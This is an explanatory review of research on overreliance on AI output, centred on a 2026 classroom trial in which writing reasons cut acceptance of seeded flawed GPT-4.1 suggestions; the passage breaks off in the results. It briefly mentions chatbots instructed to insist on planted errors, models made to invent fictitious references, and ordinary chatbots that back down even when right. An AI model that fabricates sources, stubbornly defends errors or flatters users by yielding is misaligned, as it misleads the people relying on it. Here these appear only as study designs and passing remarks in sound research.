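# Does having to explain your reasoning before accepting AI output reduce mistaken acceptances?

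## What is a mistaken acceptance, and how do experiments count one?

People who work with AI tools regularly decide whether to keep what the tools produce, such as a suggested sentence, a diagnosis, or an answer to a question. They often keep output that is wrong. One proposed remedy is to make them write down a reason for each decision before they can continue. To test this, researchers first need a way to tell which decisions were mistakes.

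In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) planted a bad suggestion to see which students in a data science course at a US university would accept it. Students wrote a short proposal for a data analysis, and GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, returned eight suggestions for improving it. The planted suggestion was to support the hypothesis with a learning theory that was invented or misapplied, and it cited publications that do not exist. To a student in a hurry, this looks like good advice because proposals should cite theory. If the student clicked "accept", the model rewrote the draft to include the bogus theory.

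A mistaken acceptance is accepting AI output that is wrong or unsuitable. Output can be true but unsuitable, as when an AI recommends a real dataset that has nothing to do with a student's question. The opposite error, a mistaken rejection, is turning down sound output. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) sort decisions the same way, using the research literature's names for these two errors, overreliance and underreliance.

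| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is sound** | Correct acceptance | Mistaken rejection (underreliance) |
| **Output is flawed** | Mistaken acceptance (overreliance) | Correct rejection |

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a stricter definition, under which a person overrelies only if they would have chosen better without the AI. By that definition, a student who accepts a made-up theory from the AI has not overrelied if they would have made one up themselves. The table covers only what the user did with the output, not what they would have done without the AI.

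It also leaves out why the user accepted the output. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid without checking it against other available information. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers errors of omission (missing a problem because the aid raised no alarm) and errors of commission (following the aid when it is wrong). A mistaken acceptance is an error of commission, but automation bias need not be the cause. For example, a student might look up the theory, misread what she finds and accept the output in good faith.

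### Why fewer acceptances is not the goal

A check on AI output cannot count as a success just because people accept less of it. A user who rejects everything makes no mistaken acceptances but also gets no help from the tool.

People sometimes ought to accept AI advice more often. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets in which people made decisions with AI advice. In one of them, the task was to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People working alone got 51% right, barely better than chance, while the AI got 87%. Anyone who accepted every AI verdict would have made a mistaken acceptance about one time in eight, but would still have done far better than people working alone.

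A check should improve discrimination, which is a person's ability to accept sound output and reject flawed output. Raees and Papangelis (2026) adopt a similar definition of "appropriate reliance" in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. They also explain why the simplest measure, how often the user agrees with the AI, is a poor one. A person who always agrees with a very accurate system will score well without having judged anything. And if the person already held the same view, agreement doesn't show whether the AI influenced them. In many experiments, participants therefore answer once before seeing the advice and again afterwards.

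### Seeded flaws

Experimenters put errors, called seeded flaws, into AI output on purpose so that they know which acceptances are mistaken. If they only watched students work with a chatbot, they would have to grade every suggestion afterwards, and one group might happen to get more bad suggestions than another.

Tao and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to write one sound and one flawed suggestion on each of four topics. The flaws were the bogus theory, an irrelevant data source, an illogical reading of possible results, and a structure that delayed the hypothesis until after a long stretch of background. Because the model wrote new suggestions for every draft, some could have been mislabeled as sound or flawed. The first author checked 152 suggestions and found that 147 (96.7%) were as intended. The other five were meant to be sound but had faults, such as criticizing a writing problem that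 the draft did not have. The suggestions labeled flawed therefore seem reliable, but a few of the rejections counted as mistaken may have been correct.

Liu and colleagues planted 11 hand-picked errors in a chatbot's summary of a science article (one was that sneezing flushes out "cells" rather than particulates) and 20 in its travel advice for Copenhagen, then counted how many remained in participants' own work. Other experimenters simulate the AI instead of using a working one, as in 7 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

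This control makes the experiments less realistic. Half of the suggestions in the writing experiment had a serious flaw, a much higher rate than current models produce, and Tao and colleagues warn against treating their acceptance rates as estimates for ordinary use. Only the comparison between groups is very informative. It is unclear whether the experiments overstate or understate mistaken acceptance. Frequent errors might make people more careful, in which case they would miss errors more easily when errors are rarer. Seeded errors can also be unusually persistent. Liu and colleagues told their chatbot to stand by its mistakes when participants challenged it, whereas ordinary chatbots often back down, sometimes even when they were right.

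### Reading the numbers

Suppose two groups each review 100 sound and 100 flawed suggestions. The first group works as usual and accepts 60 of the flawed ones. The second group must give reasons before accepting a suggestion, and it accepts 40 of the flawed ones. The difference is 20 percentage points (60% minus 40%).

Many papers also report odds ratios, because the standard statistical model for yes-or-no decisions produces them. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it does not. The odds of accepting a flawed suggestion are 60/40, or 1.5, in the first group and 40/60, or about 0.67, in the second. The odds ratio is the second group's odds divided by the first's, or about 0.44. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The second group was two-thirds as likely to accept a flawed suggestion (40 against 60), though it is easy to misread 0.44 as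 "44% as likely". An odds ratio also does not correspond to a fixed difference in percentage points. A fall from 22% to 2% is 20 points, the same as a fall from 60% to 40%, but its odds ratio is about 0.07.

Neither number shows whether users got better at telling good from bad or just became harder to please. For that, researchers borrow from signal detection theory, a framework for separating how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. It starts from two rates:

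- H, the "hit rate", is the share of sound output that the user accepts.
- F, the "false alarm rate", is the share of flawed output that the user accepts, in other words the rate of mistaken acceptance.

The formulas then are:

*d′* = *z*(H) − *z*(F)

*c* = −½ [*z*(H) + *z*(F)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, *d′* ("d-prime"), measures how well a user tells sound output from flawed output. It is zero when the user accepts both equally often, and it grows as the two rates move apart. Bias, *c*, measures the user's general leaning, whether the output is sound or flawed. It is negative if the user tends to accept output and positive if the user tends to reject it.

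Now give the invented users some sound suggestions to lose, and add a third group whose prompt only makes them warier.

| Invented group | Sound accepted (H) | Flawed accepted (F) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Prompt that improves judgment | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Prompt that only breeds suspicion | 63% | 40% | 0.59 | −0.04 |

Both prompts prevent the same number of mistaken acceptances, but the suspicious users also accept 17 percentage points less of the sound output, and their *d′* is unchanged. Odds ratios can also show this if a paper reports them separately for sound and flawed output. Compared with the group with no prompt, the suspicious users have odds ratios of about 0.43 for sound suggestions and 0.44 for flawed ones, so their odds of accepting fell by about the same proportion for both. The users with better judgment have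 odds ratios of 1 for sound suggestions and 0.44 for flawed ones.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that overall accuracy is no substitute for counting mistaken acceptances. Two reviewers might each see ten sound and ten flawed suggestions. One accepts nine of the sound and five of the flawed, while the other accepts five of the sound and one of the flawed. Both make 14 correct decisions out of 20, and they have the same *d′*, a measure of how well they distinguish sound suggestions from flawed ones. But the first reviewer accepts five times as many flawed suggestions.

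### How common mistaken acceptances are

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale. In the first of three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot followed its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong.

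The second figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people choose the tempting wrong answer without any help. Participants without a chatbot solved only 45.8% of the problems, while those with access solved 31.5% when the chatbot was set to give wrong answers. That difference of about 14 percentage points is a safer measure of the harm.

Talking with an assistant does not seem to help people recognize that it is unreliable either. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss science, logic and probability questions with an assistant over five conversations. When participants never learned the correct answers, they came round to the assistant's position 48% of the time if it was consistently wrong and 38% of the time if it was consistently right.

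Mistaken rejection is also common. Berger and colleagues' ten datasets contain over 41,000 decisions. When people's own judgment conflicted with the AI's, they adopted correct advice only 34% of the time and resisted wrong advice 80% of the time.

In one respect, this is the reverse of what Shaw and Nave found. The formulas above give a *c* of about −1.1 for Shaw and Nave's averages, a strong leaning towards acceptance, and about +0.6 for those of Berger and colleagues, a leaning towards rejection. The settings partly explain the difference, since Shaw and Nave's participants had chosen to ask the chatbot, whereas the others already had an answer of their own to defend. But *d′* is low in both studies, at roughly 0.6 and 0.4. Although these figures are rough, because they come from averages over many people and tasks, they suggest that whether people lean towards trust or distrust depends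 heavily on the situation, and that weak discrimination is the more general problem.

### What a justification prompt is

A justification prompt requires the user to state a reason for accepting or rejecting AI output before going on. In the writing experiment, it was a request for a brief written reason beside each of the eight suggestions. Justification prompts are a type of cognitive forcing function, an interface step at the moment of decision meant to interrupt quick judgment and make the user think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that cognitive forcing functions reduced overreliance more than showing people the AI's explanations did.

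The idea behind them is dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, intuitive mode and a slow, analytical one. On this account, people accept bad output because they judge it intuitively before they analyze it, and a forced pause or question gives them a chance to think analytically. The theory has critics, and it does not cover every error. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) notes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do. Thinking more slowly does not supply the missing knowledge.

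Several more familiar devices resemble a justification prompt but require less of the user. A warning label requires no action, and people can ignore it. A delay makes the user wait, but the user may spend that time thinking about something other than the output. A confirmation click ("Are you sure?") requires an action, but the user can click without having looked at the output.

Reading an AI's explanation is different from having to explain your own reasoning, because the AI supplies the reasons and the user only has to find them agreeable. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that AI explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person check the answer. If an AI says that a maze has a way out, a highlighted path lets anyone confirm it in seconds. But a list of the factors behind an AI's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend doesn't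 let anyone check the prediction. Explanations allowed this sort of checking in five of the 29 experiments they tabulated, and those were the only experiments in which explanations clearly helped people and AI together do better than either alone.

A justification prompt also leaves the checking to the user and adds no new information about whether the output is right. It only requires the user to give a reason. In the writing experiment, every student saw a note that AI content can include mistakes. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion still accepted 65% of the flawed ones, compared with 41% among those who also had to give a reason.

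## What was known before written reasons were tested on AI suggestions?

Researchers have been trying to stop people from following bad machine advice since at least the 1990s, when the advice often came from cockpit computers. Psychologists working with NASA tried reminders, training, a second crew member and accountability, which means expecting to answer to someone for a decision. Much later, computer scientists tried interfaces that make users pause, or commit to their own answer, before seeing an AI's recommendation. In 2020, a psychologist asked people to explain how they knew that a news headline was true or false, which is very similar to a justification prompt but didn't involve AI.

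These experiments give good reason to expect that a justification prompt would prevent some mistaken acceptances. They provide much less evidence about how many it would prevent, or whether it would also lead people to reject sound output.

### Wrong directives in a simulated cockpit

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates did a simplified version of a pilot's job on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol on a moving target. At the same time, they watched gauges and a map, and had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had an automated monitoring aid, a panel that announced these events and recommended what to do.

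The experimenters told the students who had the aid that it could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. Students could therefore check a directive by glancing at the gauges or the map. Over 100 events, the aid gave six wrong directives. Students obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six, or 65%, and nearly a quarter obeyed all six.

The aid also made students less watchful. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six other events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it, because its help on ordinary events outweighed the errors it caused. A remedy that simply made people ignore the aid would therefore have left them worse off.

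Students guessed that about 82% of the aid's directives were correct, when the true figure was 94%, so a belief that it was infallible doesn't explain why they obeyed it. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" also obeyed more wrong directives, with a correlation of 0.66 (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). That correlation comes from only 39 students and doesn't establish which came first, since some may have answered that way because they had noticed themselves obeying. But it fits the idea that people check more when they still feel responsible.

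A separate experiment in the same report tested whether people see the contrary evidence and discount it, or never look at it. Skitka asked 70 students to imagine that they were flying a plane when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The flight computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed engine 1 as normal and engine 2 as failing. The student had to choose which engine to shut down. Each student made this choice 18 times, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges.

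The students mostly went with whichever source was more reliable, and showed no clear preference for the computer when the two were equally reliable. If people weigh evidence this sensibly once they see it, the errors in the simulator probably came from not looking at it, and a prompt that gets users to look could help. However, the students knew exactly how reliable each source was, which nobody knows about a chatbot's suggestion, and they did not also have to operate a joystick.

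### Reminding people to verify

The report's next simulator experiment tested some remedies with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs as 96 crews. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive from the aid. The crews also received different training. Some learned that they could check the aid against the gauges and map, others learned that they must, and a third set learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them.

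Neither the word "Verify" nor the instruction that crews must verify affected how many wrong directives crews obeyed. A second crew member had no effect either, even though the experimenters told both people that they were responsible for monitoring. Only training about the errors reduced the number. Crews with that training obeyed 2.59 of the six wrong directives, against 3.84 for crews with the ordinary training, but they were no better at noticing events that the aid had missed.

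This may be only weak evidence against prompts at the moment of decision, because the word "Verify" was closer to a warning label than to a justification prompt. A student could stop reading it after the tenth time and press the button as before. The result also fits poorly with medical research that *To Trust or to Think* cites, in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases did.

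The failure of the second crew member is perhaps more surprising, since a colleague in the next seat could act as both a check and an audience. But sitting together did not require either person to explain anything to the other, and the co-pilot also had a stack of multiplication problems to do.

### Answering for one's decisions

In a master's thesis reviewing the research, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) describes responsibility as an obligation and accountability as a readiness to explain what one did. Psychologists had studied how accountability affects ordinary judgment well before they applied the idea to people's use of machines. In experiments by Philip Tetlock in the 1980s, people who expected to justify their views to someone with a different position either shifted those views or thought about them in more complex ways. Accountable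 people also gave less weight to the information they received first. This is promising for AI advice, since the AI's answer is often the first thing a user sees.

Early results with automated aids were also promising. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) found less automation bias among people who felt accountable for their performance or accuracy, in two different groups of participants. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some participants accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These participants missed fewer events and obeyed fewer wrong directives than people who were not accountable.

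Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer displays replace most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. Making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But when the researchers went back over the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable had made fewer errors, regardless of what the experimenters had told them.

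That last finding is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers found it after the fact, and careful pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments without the feeling causing the checking. The null result is also hard to interpret. The effect may have been small, or the experiment may have had too few people to detect it. The pilots may also have had little to gain, because professional pilots already answer to an employer and a regulator for every flight, and an experimenter's instructions add little to that. If so, having to give reasons might help students more than professionals, which would matter for the 2026 trial because all of its participants were students.

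A smaller experiment suggests that accountability helps most when the automated aid is less reliable. In Shah and Bliss (2017), *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated military task with help from an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. Split evenly across two levels of reliability and two of accountability, each group would have only 13 students, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

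Wilkins found just two published experiments on accountability with automation, this one and the one from 2000, and both showed a benefit. But the count omits the study of professional pilots, which had the one clearly discouraging result, so a reader who relied on the count would be too optimistic.

In the earlier studies, a researcher was in the room as an authority figure, and people may simply have been behaving well for the experimenter. Someone who types a reason into a box on a website usually has no one watching. Wilkins tested whether accountability works without an audience in the room by having 40 people play a computer game alongside an automated agent. Half of them expected an interview afterwards about their decisions, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data.

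The two groups differed on three of the eleven measures: the amount of resources they shared, their own scores and their automated partners' scores. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, which was meant to check whether the accountable group felt accountable. The comparison group thought that nothing they did would be recorded, so they may have played differently because they were not taking the game seriously. The experiment is weak evidence that accountability can work at a distance.

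Accountability in these studies also applied to a whole session, whereas a justification prompt appears at every decision, and there may be nobody who reads the answers. So the cockpit research cannot show whether people examine a suggestion more carefully because they must put a reason into words or because they think someone will judge it.

### Making people stop before they see the advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried to make people think more without making them accountable to anyone. They borrowed the approach from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" to interrupt their first impressions.

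Participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavor, choosing both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI recommended replacements and explained each one by giving the estimated reduction in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavor. For a quarter of the meals, the AI failed to recognize the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and recommended replacing a harmless one. As in the cockpit simulator, people could see the error for themselves, because the missed ingredient, such as bread or rice, was visible in the photograph.

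The experiment included three cognitive forcing designs:

- **On demand:** the AI's recommendation stayed hidden unless the participant clicked a button to see it.
- **Update:** participants gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their minds.
- **Wait:** participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the recommendation appeared after 30 seconds.

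For comparison, two plain designs showed the recommendation and explanation immediately, and one of them also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Another version had no AI. The analysis covers 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person tried two designs, with 12 scored meals in each.

The table shows how people chose which ingredient to replace in the meals the AI got wrong. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

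| Design | Followed the AI's wrong choice | Chose correctly | Made a different error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain explanations | 64% | 8% | 27% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% | 26% |
| No AI | n/a | 49% | n/a |

Compared with plain explanations, cognitive forcing reduced mistaken acceptances by 16 percentage points and more than tripled the share of correct answers. But people with no AI did far better than either group. About half of the participants could identify the worst ingredient unaided, and bad advice still led many of them to answer wrongly even when the interface made them pause. The benefit was smaller for the complete decision, which also required choosing the best replacement. People got 9% of these meals right with cognitive forcing, 3% with plain explanations and 18% with no AI. The difference in how often they followed the AI's full recommendation (26% with cognitive forcing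 and 30% with plain explanations) was not significant.

Over all meals, including those on which the AI was right, cognitive forcing made no difference compared with plain explanations, although the researchers had predicted an overall improvement. People identified the worst ingredient 57% of the time with cognitive forcing, 56% with plain explanations and 42% with no AI.

The cognitive forcing group did much better when the AI was wrong but no better overall, so it must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. Because the AI was right on three meals out of four, the figures imply that people followed about 72% of correct advice with plain explanations and 67% with cognitive forcing. The forcing designs therefore prevented 16 mistaken acceptances per 100 pieces of wrong advice and caused about 5 mistaken rejections per 100 pieces of right advice. Right advice was three times as common,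 so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

These rates suggest that cognitive forcing improved people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, though it remained low. Sensitivity (*d′*) rises from about 0.2 to about 0.5. Bias (*c*) moves from about −0.5 to −0.2, so people also became less ready to accept advice in general. These are rough estimates based on averages over many people. The same designs would have looked much better overall if the AI had been wrong half the time, so experiments with many seeded flaws can exaggerate their benefit.

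### No one had to give a reason

None of the three designs required participants to say why they agreed or disagreed with the AI. The experiment is therefore evidence for some cognitive forcing functions related to written reasons, but it doesn't show that written reasons work. It is easy to cite as if it did, because a justification prompt is also a cognitive forcing function.

Those related designs may also have worked in ways that a justification prompt cannot. In the on-demand design, participants could finish a meal task without opening the AI's recommendation, and those who didn't open it couldn't follow it. In the update design, participants already had their own answers, which people are often reluctant to abandon. By contrast, a student who must justify accepting a suggestion has already read it. It may sound good, and she may have had no view on the matter before it appeared.

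The 30-second wait tests the effect of extra time more directly, but that delay also came before the advice rather than after it. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so this experiment cannot show whether hiding the advice, committing to an answer or waiting helped most.

### Did people dislike it?

*To Trust or to Think* is known partly for the finding, reported in its abstract, that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. However, the differences in average ratings were small. On five-point scales, people rated their trust in the AI at 3.72 with cognitive forcing and 3.91 with plain explanations, and their wish to use the system frequently at 3.62 and 3.78. Neither difference was significant. People did find the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64), but they did not find the task any harder.

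The evidence that an interface has to be unpopular to be effective is mainly correlational. People who trusted and liked a system more did worse when its AI was wrong. That would be likely with any design, since people who trust an AI tend to accept its suggestions. The experiment therefore shows some irritation with cognitive forcing, but doesn't establish whether effective interfaces have to be unpopular. Writing a reason takes more work than clicking or waiting 30 seconds, and people may well mind it more.

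### Who benefits?

The researchers also used four questions from a standard scale to measure need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. They worried that an interface that demands thought might mostly help people who like thinking, and so widen the gap between them and everyone else. To check, they split participants into higher-scoring and lower-scoring halves.

Among people in the higher half for need for cognition, cognitive forcing reduced the share who followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient from 77% to 57%. In the lower half, the share fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. The share who got the complete decision right also improved significantly only in the higher half, from 2% to 11%. The researchers concluded that cognitive forcing benefits people with a high need for cognition more than those with a low one.

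This conclusion seems too strong. When the AI was wrong, the higher half went from 8% to 29% correct in identifying the worst ingredient (a gain of 21 points), and the lower half went from 9% to 26% (17 points). Both gains were large and statistically significant. Even when an improvement is significant in one group but not in another, that doesn't show that the two improvements differ. The researchers would have needed to test the difference directly, but the results they report come from separate tests on each half.

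People who enjoy thinking followed wrong advice more often than people who don't, probably because the half who enjoy it less made more errors of their own. With plain explanations, 38% of that half's answers on these meals were wrong in a way the AI had not suggested, compared with 16% in the other half. Such answers don't count as overreliance, even though they are wrong.

People with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking, trusted the designs that forced them to think less than the plain ones (3.56 against 3.89) and were less keen to use them again. Among people in the lower half for need for cognition, ratings barely differed between the two kinds of design.

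### Leaving part of the explanation out

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) later reported two experiments that tried to make people think by giving them only part of an explanation. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received an AI's suggested solution with no explanation, a full explanation, or a partial one that left them to work out the rest.

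Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, and full explanations reduced it more. This seems to be the reverse of the meal experiment, in which people who saw a full explanation right away followed the AI almost two-thirds of the time when it was wrong. The tasks may account for the difference. Anyone can check a route by adding up the lengths of its parts, so an explanation of a route can expose a mistake. In the meal experiment, the AI's figures described the replacement it recommended but not the ingredient it had overlooked. We would expect both results if Fok and Weld are right that explanations help only when they let people check the answer.

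If so, a user can lack the motivation to examine a suggestion, the means to do it, or both. A partial explanation provides some of each, but a justification prompt provides only motivation, so it should be enough only where users can find the means themselves.

People with a high need for cognition again benefited more from the AI's explanations. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, adds that participants engaged with cognitive forcing when they felt able to reason for themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI. This is sensible if the AI is good, but it means people may skip the extra thinking on the problems where they are least able to notice an error.

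### Explaining why a headline is true or false

The closest forerunner of the justification prompt comes from a study of political headlines, not AI. In *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false*, Fazio (2020) showed 501 people 24 headlines and asked how likely they would be to share each story online. Half were true and half false, and each half was split evenly between headlines that favored Republicans and headlines that favored Democrats. They looked like Facebook posts, with a photograph above the headline, and all participants knew that some were false.

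People in the control group just rated each headline. People in the other group had to respond to the request "Please explain how you know that the headline is true or false" before they could say whether they would share it.

Participants had also seen half of the headlines a few minutes earlier, in a first round that asked only how interested they were in reading each story. Fazio included this round because people on social media often see the same false story more than once, and repetition makes a claim seem truer. The table gives the average intention to share, on a scale from 1 (not at all likely) to 6 (extremely likely).

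| Headline | Control group | Explained first |
|---|---|---|
| True | 2.17 | 2.20 |
| False, all | 2.11 | 1.79 |
| False, new | 2.16 | 1.74 |
| False, seen earlier | 2.07 | 1.85 |

Explaining made people less willing to share false headlines and had no effect on their willingness to share true ones. The average rating for false headlines fell by a modest 0.32 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect looks larger when measured by the number of people, since 57% of the control group said they would be likely to share at least one false headline, compared with 39% of those who had to explain.

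For a check on AI output, the result for true headlines is the more useful one. The control group was about as willing to share false headlines as true ones, but explaining reduced willingness to share the false headlines and not the true ones. A prompt that merely made people cautious or annoyed should have reduced sharing of both. Ratings were low to begin with, which left little room for them to fall, but true and false headlines started with nearly the same ratings, so that can't explain why ratings fell only for the false ones.

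The prompt lowered ratings of new false headlines by 0.42 points, but ratings of false headlines that people had seen before fell by only 0.22. Fazio suggests that the repeated headlines already seemed more credible, so explaining did less to weaken people's belief in them, and recommends getting people to think the first time they see a post. If the same holds for AI suggestions, it would be better to ask for a reason when a suggestion first appears than after the user has read it several times or begun to build on it. That is a guess, though, because no one in this experiment was working on anything.

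This result may not carry over to AI, for several reasons. Participants only said what they would share, although other research has found that headlines people say they would share also get more shares on Twitter. More importantly, people share stories for many reasons, such as finding them funny or flattering to their own side. The control group never had to think about whether a headline was true, so the prompt may have helped just by raising the question. Someone deciding whether to accept an AI's edit to their own proposal is presumably already thinking about quality, and would gain less from such a reminder.

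The false headlines may also have been easier to recognize than a typical AI error. Fazio notes that results could differ when it is less obvious which stories are suspect. A reader who follows the news can often tell that a sensational headline is false by remembering what else has happened. A student has no such knowledge to check an unfamiliar learning theory against, and can write a sincere reason for accepting one that does not exist.

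### The missing experiment

Before September 2026, no trial had isolated the effect of requiring a written reason. Such a trial would have to give two groups the same mixture of sound and flawed AI suggestions and make both accept or reject each one separately, with only one group also writing down why. If the comparison group could instead accept everything with a single click, any improvement might come from having to look at the suggestions one by one rather than from the writing.

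## What did the 2026 trial of written justification find?

Tao and colleagues published a trial of written justification in September 2026. Students who had to write reasons accepted far fewer of the flawed AI suggestions than students who did not, and about as many of the sound ones.

### The exercise

The trial took place during an ordinary class activity in a data science course focused on education. More than 200 students were enrolled, mostly advanced undergraduates and master's students, in fields ranging from computer science to communication. The instructors introduced the activity as preparation for a class discussion and did not tell students to be critical of the AI. They also didn't grade it, so students had little reason to put effort into their answers. Tao and colleagues suspect that a justification prompt would have a larger effect in graded work.

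Students first had 20 minutes to write a short proposal that took a side in a debate about how to design teaching and explained how educational data could test their position. The instructions called for a testable hypothesis, an appropriate data source, a suitable method of analysis and a clear structure. The 129 drafts in the main comparison averaged 359 words and took students about 12 minutes each. Nearly half of the students (46%) said they had used AI while drafting. Most of these had used it to improve their writing, though two said it had written the whole essay.

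GPT-4.1 then produced eight suggestions for each draft, one sound and one flawed for each of the four topics in the instructions. Tao and colleagues chose this model partly because it was cheap enough for a large class. The researchers had asked for the flaws, so it matters less that much stronger models were available by late 2026.

| | Topic | Quality | What the model suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
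| A | Theory | Sound | Relevant theory to support the hypothesis |
| B | Data | Sound | Useful details to add about data collection |
| C | Theory | Flawed | An invented or misapplied theory, with fictitious references |
| D | Data | Flawed | A data source irrelevant to the proposal |
| E | Analysis | Sound | A feasible improvement to the analysis |
| F | Analysis | Flawed | An illogical interpretation of possible results |
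| G | Writing | Sound | A fix for a real problem of clarity, organization or grammar |
| H | Writing | Flawed | A structure that put the hypothesis after a long background section |

These flaws call for different kinds of checking. To catch the invented theory, a student needs to know something about learning theories or look it up. Students should notice the irrelevant data source if they compare it with their own research question. They could spot an illogical interpretation by reasoning alone, such as one that treats the lack of a significant difference between two teaching methods as proof that they work equally well.

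The last flaw is more debatable. Many good academic papers put the hypothesis after the background, and the suggestion was wrong only because a short proposal should state its main idea early. Accepting it is a less serious mistake than citing a theory that doesn't exist, but the trial counts each as one mistaken acceptance.

To check that the model had followed instructions, the first author read the 152 suggestions for 19 students and judged that 147 (96.7%) were as intended. All 76 suggestions meant to be flawed were flawed. Of the 76 meant to be sound, three overstated a theoretical claim, one proposed an unsuitable analysis and one pointed to a writing problem that the draft didn't have. Because the check found no sound suggestions among the 76 meant to be flawed, the true share of such errors is probably below about 4%. However, the check relied on one person, who knew what each suggestion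 was supposed to be.

All students saw the eight suggestions together, in the order shown in the table. The fixed order made the later class discussion easier because everyone could compare decisions on the same list, but it also means the trial can't cleanly rank the four flaws by difficulty. If students accepted the bad structure more often than the bad data source, it might have been harder to spot, or they might have been tired by the time they reached it, since it was the last item. The order was the same for every group, so it doesn't bias the comparison between them.

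After deciding, students reflected on their rewritten drafts and discussed the exercise with one another. Tao and colleagues measured the quality of students' decisions but did not assess whether the rewritten drafts were any better.

### Three ways of deciding

The researchers randomly assigned 196 students to three groups that differed only in how they recorded their decisions:

- **Justification** (65 students): accept or reject each suggestion, and write a brief reason for each decision.
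- **Selection-only** (65 students): accept or reject each suggestion, with no reason required.
- **Batch** (66 students): choose to accept all the suggestions, reject them all or accept some. Students who chose "some" went on to a second screen to pick which ones.

The batch group was supposed to show what happens with ordinary AI writing tools, which tend to return a long list of revisions and ask whether to apply them all. Accepting everything takes one click, while choosing among the suggestions takes a decision and an action for each. Comparing all three groups could have shown how much deciding on each suggestion separately helps and how much writing down reasons adds.

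Because of a mistake in setting up the survey software, students in the batch group who chose "some" could not select more than one suggestion on the second screen. This made their selections uninformative, but their choice of "some" was still meaningful because they had made it before meeting the problem. Tao and colleagues therefore used the group only as a rough baseline for how many students accept everything, and did not analyze which suggestions its members picked. Nobody knows what share of the flawed suggestions these students would have accepted if the screen had worked.

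The main comparison is between the justification group and the selection-only group, which were both free of the error, so it doesn't depend on the batch group.

One student in the justification group and four in the batch group did not finish, which left 64 students who gave reasons, 65 who only selected and 62 in the batch group. Dropouts can bias a trial like this, because a tedious task can drive away the least careful people and make those who remain look better. But even if the student who dropped out of the justification group would have accepted all four flawed suggestions, that group's rate of mistaken acceptance would have risen only from 41% to about 42%. The groups had similar drafts, drafting times and reported AI use before the experiment began.

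The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not confirm that each response came from a different student. Teaching assistants were in the room, which makes duplicates unlikely.

### How many suggestions students accepted

| | Selection-only | Justification | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% | +5 points |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% | −24 points |
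| Gap between sound and flawed | 16 points | 45 points | +29 points |

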